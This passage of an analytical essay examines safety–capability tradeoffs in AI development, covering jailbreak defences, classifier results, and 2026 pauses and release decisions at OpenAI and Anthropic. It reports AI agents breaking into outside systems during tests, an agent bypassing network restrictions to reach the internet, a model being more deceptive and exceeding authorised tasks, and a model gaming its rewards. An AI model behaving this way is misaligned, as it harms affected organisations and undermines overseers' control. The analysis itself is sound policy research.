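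A good linear fit doesn't rule out a mild curve, since a frontier with ρ = 1.1 is almost straight. The trained models may also be below the frontier. Plaut's training data included attempts that were both safe and helpful, such as using tools to find the missing information before acting, but the models didn't learn to do this consistently.

One possible explanation for the line is that training changed how often the models acted, but not how well they acted. Acting directly but unsafely typically scored 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, while offering the user clear options without acting scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. If a model acts unsafely on some tasks and offers options on the rest, its average scores fall on the straight line between those two pairs of scores. Plaut did not test this, and leaves open whether the line comes from DPO, from too little data or from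 a real conflict between the goals.

A developer can do better than such a mix by choosing carefully which requests to treat strictly. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) combines a helpful model with a more cautious one. The helpful model ranks the possible answers, and the system uses the top answer if it leads the others by a large enough margin. Otherwise the cautious model picks from the leading candidates. Changing the required margin gives a range of safety levels without retraining either model.

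The baseline for this rule is sending requests to the two models at random, which gives a straight line. In tests with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, including a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, the rule did better than random routing. So the frontier bows outward from the straight line when the system can tell which requests need caution. However, the harm measure depends on the cautious model's own judgement of the answers, so it misses any harm that model overlooks.

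The cost of safety can also depend on the training data. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives theoretical limits for two ways of fine-tuning a model while keeping it safe, and these limits depend partly on how similar the datasets are and how much their contexts overlap. A single safety–capability frontier is therefore unlikely to fit every model and task.

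### New methods move the whole frontier

Anthropic's work on classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers for dangerous content, shows how quickly a frontier can move. The classifiers defend against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) paid outsiders to attack a guarded model, then replayed a sample of the attacks against four levels of defence. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with ordinary safety training. Adding a classifier for requests cut the success rate to 2%, and adding another for answers cut it to 0.5%.

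These four levels show diminishing returns from the last layer, at least in percentage points, but they aren't a frontier, because Sharma and colleagues report costs for complete systems. The system the outsiders attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version allowed fewer attacks through and refused only about 1.74%. A related system for chemical weapons blocked over 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

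A single classifier has a frontier, because a stricter threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues tried many thresholds and kept those that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on wrongful refusals. One limit was 5 percentage points on *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound harmful because they were rewritten from toxic ones.

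*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later designs. The exchange classifier reads each answer together with the request that led to it. The two-stage system sends only suspicious exchanges to its more compute-intensive classifier. The production system does its first check with a probe that reads the protected model's internal activity and uses very little compute.

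| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

If only the first two designs existed, halving the rate of vulnerabilities would cost a developer 50% more. The production system has the lowest rate of all and costs less than 4% as much as the last generation. It is worse than the two-stage system only in refusing slightly more ordinary requests. The four rows show successive improvements in method, so a curve drawn through them would not show what more safety costs.

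The differences in safety are also uncertain, much more so than the fall in computing cost. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the last-generation system, 2 in the exchange classifier, 5 in the two-stage system and 1 in the production system. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is consistent with a true rate from about 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, and the other three measured rates are within that range. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and rewards for attackers changed partway through.

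Lowering the overhead of classifiers helps only the developers that use them, so in the race models it would tend to raise the safety that developers choose. We can't tell from the lower overhead alone whether the new safety–capability frontier is more or less curved than the old one.

OpenAI moved the frontier differently, by changing how its models respond to risky requests. A model trained to refuse makes a corner choice on each request, either answering in full or declining. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that rewards helpfulness and penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity, so the model can give a partial answer. Compared with the earlier o3 model, GPT-5 was safer on requests for information with both harmless and harmful uses, and substantially more helpful. GPT-5 and o3 differ in other ways too, but the paper also reports gains in controlled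 experiments.

Some precautions may not reduce capability at all. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that letting a reasoning model think for longer lowers an attacker's chance of success on many tasks, and notes that longer thinking generally improves performance too. It also uses more computing power and slows the model's answers. The gain in robustness was clearest for tasks with unambiguous rules about what counts as a violation.

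Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to make models ignorant of medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. They trained a model at each of a series of filtering thresholds, which removed between 3% and 50% of the training text. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing individual tokens (words or word fragments) preserved more knowledge of biology than removing whole documents.

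In Rathi and Radford's largest models, removing tokens from the training data slowed the learning of medicine as much as cutting computing power by a factor of about 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing documents. They saw no noticeable loss on multiple-choice tests of other subjects. They used medicine as a stand-in because their models were too small to have dangerous capabilities. Removing real weapons knowledge could cause a different loss of useful capability, since that knowledge may overlap more or less with useful science.

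### From benchmark scores to the probability of disaster

In the race models, safety is the probability that a system causes no disaster, while these studies measure it by counting harmful answers or successful attacks, or by giving scores from 0 to 3. Converting one kind of measure into the other can change the shape of the frontier.

The three versions of s1.1-32B illustrate this. Suppose a disaster happens if an attacker gets at least one harmful answer in a certain number of attempts, and each attempt succeeds independently at the measured rate. Alternatively, suppose the attacker needs harmful answers to two questions and gets one try at each. Each version's accuracy is the same as before.

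| What causes a disaster | Chance with no safety training | Chance with SafeChain | Chance with DirectRefusal | Accuracy lost per point of risk removed, no training to SafeChain | Accuracy lost per point of risk removed, SafeChain to DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two questions, both answered | 36% | 9.5% | 0.006% | 0.26 | 2.5 |
| One attempt | 60% | 31% | 0.8% | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| Any of 3 attempts | 94% | 67% | 2.4% | 0.26 | 0.37 |
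| Any of 5 attempts | 99% | 84% | 3.9% | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Any of 10 attempts | 99.99% | 97% | 7.7% | 2.8 | 0.27 |

The safety–capability frontier is concave if an attacker gets one attempt, but convex if they get five or more. SafeChain halves the rate of harmful answers, but an attacker with ten attempts still succeeds 97% of the time. When the frontier is convex, a developer with an additive payoff would choose either no safety training or DirectRefusal. If a disaster requires several harmful answers in sequence, partial safety works much better, and the frontier is more strongly concave than the benchmark suggests.

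Real attacks involve repeated attempts and several steps. Sharma and colleagues use a simplified model in which an attacker must complete many steps to build a weapon. They assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful attacker. If ten steps all needed detailed answers, such an attacker would succeed about 0.6% of the time. Both calculations assume independence, which matters because a method that gets past a safeguard once will probably work again.

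The benefit of safeguards against the worst risks may therefore come all at once. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all dangerous questions in a field and in effect turn a guarded model into an unguarded one. If attackers share what they find, going from four universal jailbreaks to one may achieve little, while removing the last one may achieve a great deal. The last one may also be the hardest to find. In the programme that Cunningham and colleagues ran, no paid attacker found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to every question from the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools.

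Partial protection still has some value if it makes attacks slower or less useful. The universal jailbreaks for the last-generation system took an average of 27 hours to find, and the only one found for the exchange classifier took 100 hours, which would deter some attackers. Jailbreaks that disguise a request can also make the model less capable. On GPQA, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally but 49% under one such attack and 32% under another.

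The capability scores have a similar problem, because performance in a race model means whatever decides who wins. DirectRefusal left s1.1-32B less accurate than the base model was before reasoning training (32.5% against 40.8%), which would probably be ruinous for a company selling a reasoning model. Refusing 0.05% of ordinary requests would hardly affect most customers. But Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in wrongful refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so a company selling mainly to chemists would face a steeper frontier than one selling mainly to programmers.

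## Do AI developers' own decisions look partial or all-or-nothing?

Most of the decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 were yes-or-no choices about something specific, such as a training run, a release or a group of users. Together they amount to partial safety, because each company stopped some of its work and continued the rest. This overall pattern isn't enough to determine the shape of the tradeoff, because a curved frontier, a prize that a disaster would destroy and pressure from outsiders can each lead to partial safety.

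### What OpenAI stopped and what it continued

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed these workloads one at a time and restarted those that met new security requirements. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for deployment.

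The delays varied with the kind of work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls after the two weeks, while a large reinforcement learning run was delayed until 28 August. On 1 September, the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI also tightened its monitoring of models as they work. It says this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their outputs. The figure covers only the monitored work, so it doesn't show what share of its total computing power OpenAI uses for safety.

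The release of GPT-6 Astra in September was partial too. OpenAI initially limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to people who defend computer systems. Other users got a version with stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its hacking rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk face stricter refusals. OpenAI expected these safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work.

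### What Anthropic stopped and what it continued

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. In response, it paused reinforcement learning only in its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. The pause lasted several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Most of the training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments stayed off until staff could review them by hand. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the announcement, concludes that neither Anthropic nor the other company it discusses fully paused, and that each stopped the parts of its work that it couldn't trust.

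Anthropic had made larger changes in the spring. In early April it began moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left capability training for safety work, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic describes the people it moved only as "a portion of the company" and doesn't give their share of its staff.

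Also in April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using and brought those back only after fixing them.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced a further delay, putting off pretraining of the company's next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large dataset. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued, and that dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused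 the general release of new frontier models.

Amodei also announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research aimed at making later models more capable. A waiting period can have any length, so choosing 14 days is closer to an interior choice than deciding whether to release or withhold a model. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* contrasts the 14 days with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends, and attributes the difference to pressure from rivals and investors.

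Anthropic therefore accepts a 14-day wait on its own, which is between 16% and 23% of the wait that Amodei, its head, would like every leading developer to observe. Race models predict this behaviour, since developers can gain from a common minimum standard that none of them would choose alone. But Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen it, so its length may reflect caution about a new rule as much as competition.

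### Releases, thresholds and pledges

OpenAI's clearest all-or-nothing decision was to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

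The new model was also less likely to give up before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted limits while letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI therefore had to choose between a more capable, less safe model and the one it already sold. Its decision to cancel the launch suggests that it cared more about the difference in safety than about the difference in capability. The decision doesn't show the shape of the tradeoff curve between the two models, and OpenAI might have preferred an intermediate model to either. It is still refining the underlying model, so it may yet release something in between.

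Jain's two remarks also describe different ways of deciding. A developer that makes tradeoffs would accept a little more deception for a large enough gain in capability, but a developer with a fixed bar would not.

Capability thresholds are all-or-nothing by design. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. A model crosses it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Crossing the threshold triggers stronger safeguards during development and before release. A small improvement in a model could therefore greatly increase the required precautions.

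OpenAI's precautions rose in several steps. It released the first model it treated as "High" in hacking ability in February 2026, and says it strengthened its safeguards with each launch after that. On 7 August, when it thought Astra might be "Critical", it began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. These steps followed improvements in OpenAI's own models, so they are not evidence about how safety changes when rivals get closer.

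Anthropic's all-or-nothing decision went in the opposite direction. It had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back this commitment in February 2026, in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy. That month, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

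This change ties a pause to competition more directly than any other decision described here. It also resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model of teams that know one another's capabilities, in which the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. But safety in that model falls gradually as the lead shrinks, whereas a pledge to pause only with a significant lead stops applying once the lead is no longer significant.

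Anthropic still took safety precautions when it dropped the pledge. In the same month, it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. It also delayed releasing Mythos. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of Anthropic, quotes Amodei as saying that the company held the model back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

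### Did incidents or competition drive the changes?

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced more precautions in the second half of 2026, whereas safety should have fallen as rivals caught up if closer competition makes developers less careful. By November, according to Amodei, American AI companies were rarely more than a few months apart. The table lists the reasons the companies gave for their decisions.

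| Date in 2026 | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discards three days of training | Signs that the model was gaming its rewards |
| April | Anthropic moves engineers and freezes changes to its training environments | Weak defences against more capable models and attackers; flawed environments |
| July and August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | Break-ins by their own models during tests |
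| August | OpenAI extends monitoring of Astra | Signs of critical hacking ability |
| Late September | OpenAI stops training and tool use for its most capable models | An agent reached the internet from a closed environment |
| Late September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests |
| November | Anthropic delays pretraining | A higher standard of safety, with no incident |

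Incidents explain the summer pauses well. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, made between 21 July and 18 September, that their AI had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic described their pauses as responses to such incidents.

An incident also led to the nearest thing to a full stop. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added further precautions. The model in the September run was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

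The same incident showed that a strict rule can provide only partial safety. In August, OpenAI told its teams to pause activity that triggered the most serious alerts unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In September, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours.

But incidents can't explain the changes that came before July. Anthropic says it began its security effort in April because its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and the company's own use of autonomous agents had outgrown its usual controls. This suggests that developers became more careful partly because their systems became more dangerous. In the race models, more dangerous systems mean a larger loss from a disaster, or a greater sacrifice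 to reach the same level of safety. These have opposite effects on how much safety developers choose, which makes the effect of competition even harder to isolate.

The companies stopped work abruptly and restarted it gradually. A company that has just discovered a weakness may not know which of its workloads are safe, so it stops many of them and restarts each one after checking it. A developer would have the same reason to do this whether its frontier was curved or straight. The abrupt stops therefore mostly reflect sudden changes in what the companies knew.

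Anthropic's two main delays loosely fit the idea that safety falls as a lead shrinks. It held Mythos back for about four months when it believed it led by several months. In November, with rivals closer, it delayed pretraining by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei calling six weeks "substantial" because the gaps between companies are so short. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up about half of the lead. But one delay affected a release and the other training, and two cases can't establish a trend. Anthropic was also holding back other releases in November, so it may not have sacrificed less overall.

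Competitive pressure may also help determine how long the new caution lasts, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The article reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called OpenAI's August pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing means developers give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not that they delay for a fixed period.

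### How much did the delays cost?

A pause is evidence about the tradeoff only if the developer loses something by pausing. OpenAI says its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Amodei called Anthropic's delays costly. Neither company has published how much capability it gave up.

Outsiders can't easily check the delays. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is complete. Anthropic also kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

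The best evidence that Anthropic moved the date is the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. Among the business risks listed there, Anthropic said that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, but the rise can't show what investors thought of the delay. An important stock index added the company that day, so funds that follow the index had to buy its shares.

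Safety may also bring commercial benefits. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. In race-model terms, a precaution that attracts staff or customers counts partly toward performance. A developer that adopts it may be giving up little or nothing, so its choice is weak evidence of how it would handle a precaution that brings only expense and delay.

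### Why the same conduct fits several explanations

Even a perfect record of these decisions would not show a company's safety level, which is the probability that its systems cause no disaster. Pausing the riskiest tenth of its work might remove most of the danger, so the share of work paused does not measure that probability. A company might also pause only that tenth because it believes the rest is safe, in which case it is aiming for full safety while doing most of its work. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do something similar when they pace, advancing at partial speed without facing risk.

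Suppose, though, that we could measure a developer's safety level and found it to be 0.4. At least three explanations would fit:

- The frontier is straight and a disaster would destroy the prize, with decisiveness m = 5 and enmity e = 1.
- The frontier is curved (ρ = 2) and the developer would keep the prize but pay for the harm, with m = 1 and a harm worth 0.2 of the prize.
- The frontier is straight and the developer would keep the prize, with m = 1 and a harm worth 0.1 of the prize. It would choose no safety, but outsiders insist on a level of 0.4.

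The next table shows how safety would respond to three changes, calculated from the earlier formulas for two equal developers. The last column adds a penalty, equal to a tenth of the prize, for a developer whose system causes a disaster.

| Explanation | Safety now | If decisiveness doubles | If safety costs half as much performance | If a new penalty applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight frontier, prize destroyed | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.49 |
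| Curved frontier, prize kept | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Straight frontier, prize kept, outside pressure | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Observing how safety changes as competition tightens could show whether outsiders set its level, but it couldn't distinguish a curved frontier from a prize that a disaster destroys. With these numbers, both explanations predict the same response to tighter competition and to cheaper safety. Their predictions differ only for the penalty, and the difference between 0.49 and 0.6 would be hard to detect in real companies.

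Yes-or-no decisions could also explain partial safety, because separate choices about each training environment, release and group of users usually add up to it, like the choices about single precautions in the earlier example. To learn the shape of the frontier from these choices, we would need to know how much safety each option adds and how much performance it loses, including the precautions that the developer rejected. But companies mostly announce the precautions they adopt.

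### Who is the developer trying to satisfy?

Redwood Research's post on the safety-usefulness tradeoff offers a way to judge which of these explanations applies. It describes a reasonable developer in a hurry, which cares about safety and adopts the precautions that reduce risk most for the burden they impose. A developer that cares less about safety can also trade efficiently if it has to bargain with people who care more, such as valuable employees who might quit. Employees who can get only limited concessions will ask for the precautions they think achieve the most. In both situations, making a safety method less burdensome should lead to more safety.

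The link is much weaker when the developer answers to regulators, governments, the public or poorly informed staff. These groups may have other priorities or mistaken beliefs about what is safe, and the developer adopts whatever satisfies them. It may adopt an expensive, less useful precaution and skip a cheap, effective one that nobody asked for. Redwood Research thinks AI development will involve both kinds of situation, and that third-party pressure may well be the more important one.

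Some of the decisions in 2026 look efficient. OpenAI and Anthropic concentrated their longer pauses on the work they considered riskier. OpenAI's monitoring system runs cheap detectors on everything and sends only suspicious activity to more expensive investigators. Anthropic's April changes are also hard to attribute to public pressure, since they came before the July incidents, although its staff may have pressed for them. There was pressure inside the company by August, since Anthropic says some of its senior leaders and many employees signed a letter calling for more coordination on pacing.

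Other decisions look more like responses to outsiders. OpenAI's July pause came after its agents attacked another company, when it had strong reasons to reassure governments and customers as well as to fix the problem. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi claims that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with SB 53, a California law, separate from the policy it actually follows. If so, that framework reflects what the law requires, not how Anthropic balances safety against capability.

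The same essay argues that the companies have not given outside evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. It says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice. This is one critic's judgement, but it fits the mixed record better than any single explanation.

Anthropic's 14-day wait could provide a better test, because the company can change it by small amounts. If the wait shortened gradually as rivals caught up, that would suggest Anthropic was weighing safety against its chance of winning. If it stayed at 14 days until a law required 60 and then rose to exactly 60, outside pressure would be the better explanation. But someone would have to verify the dates. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay suggests an evaluator could judge which research is exempt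 from the wait, but doesn't say that anyone will check whether Anthropic observes it.
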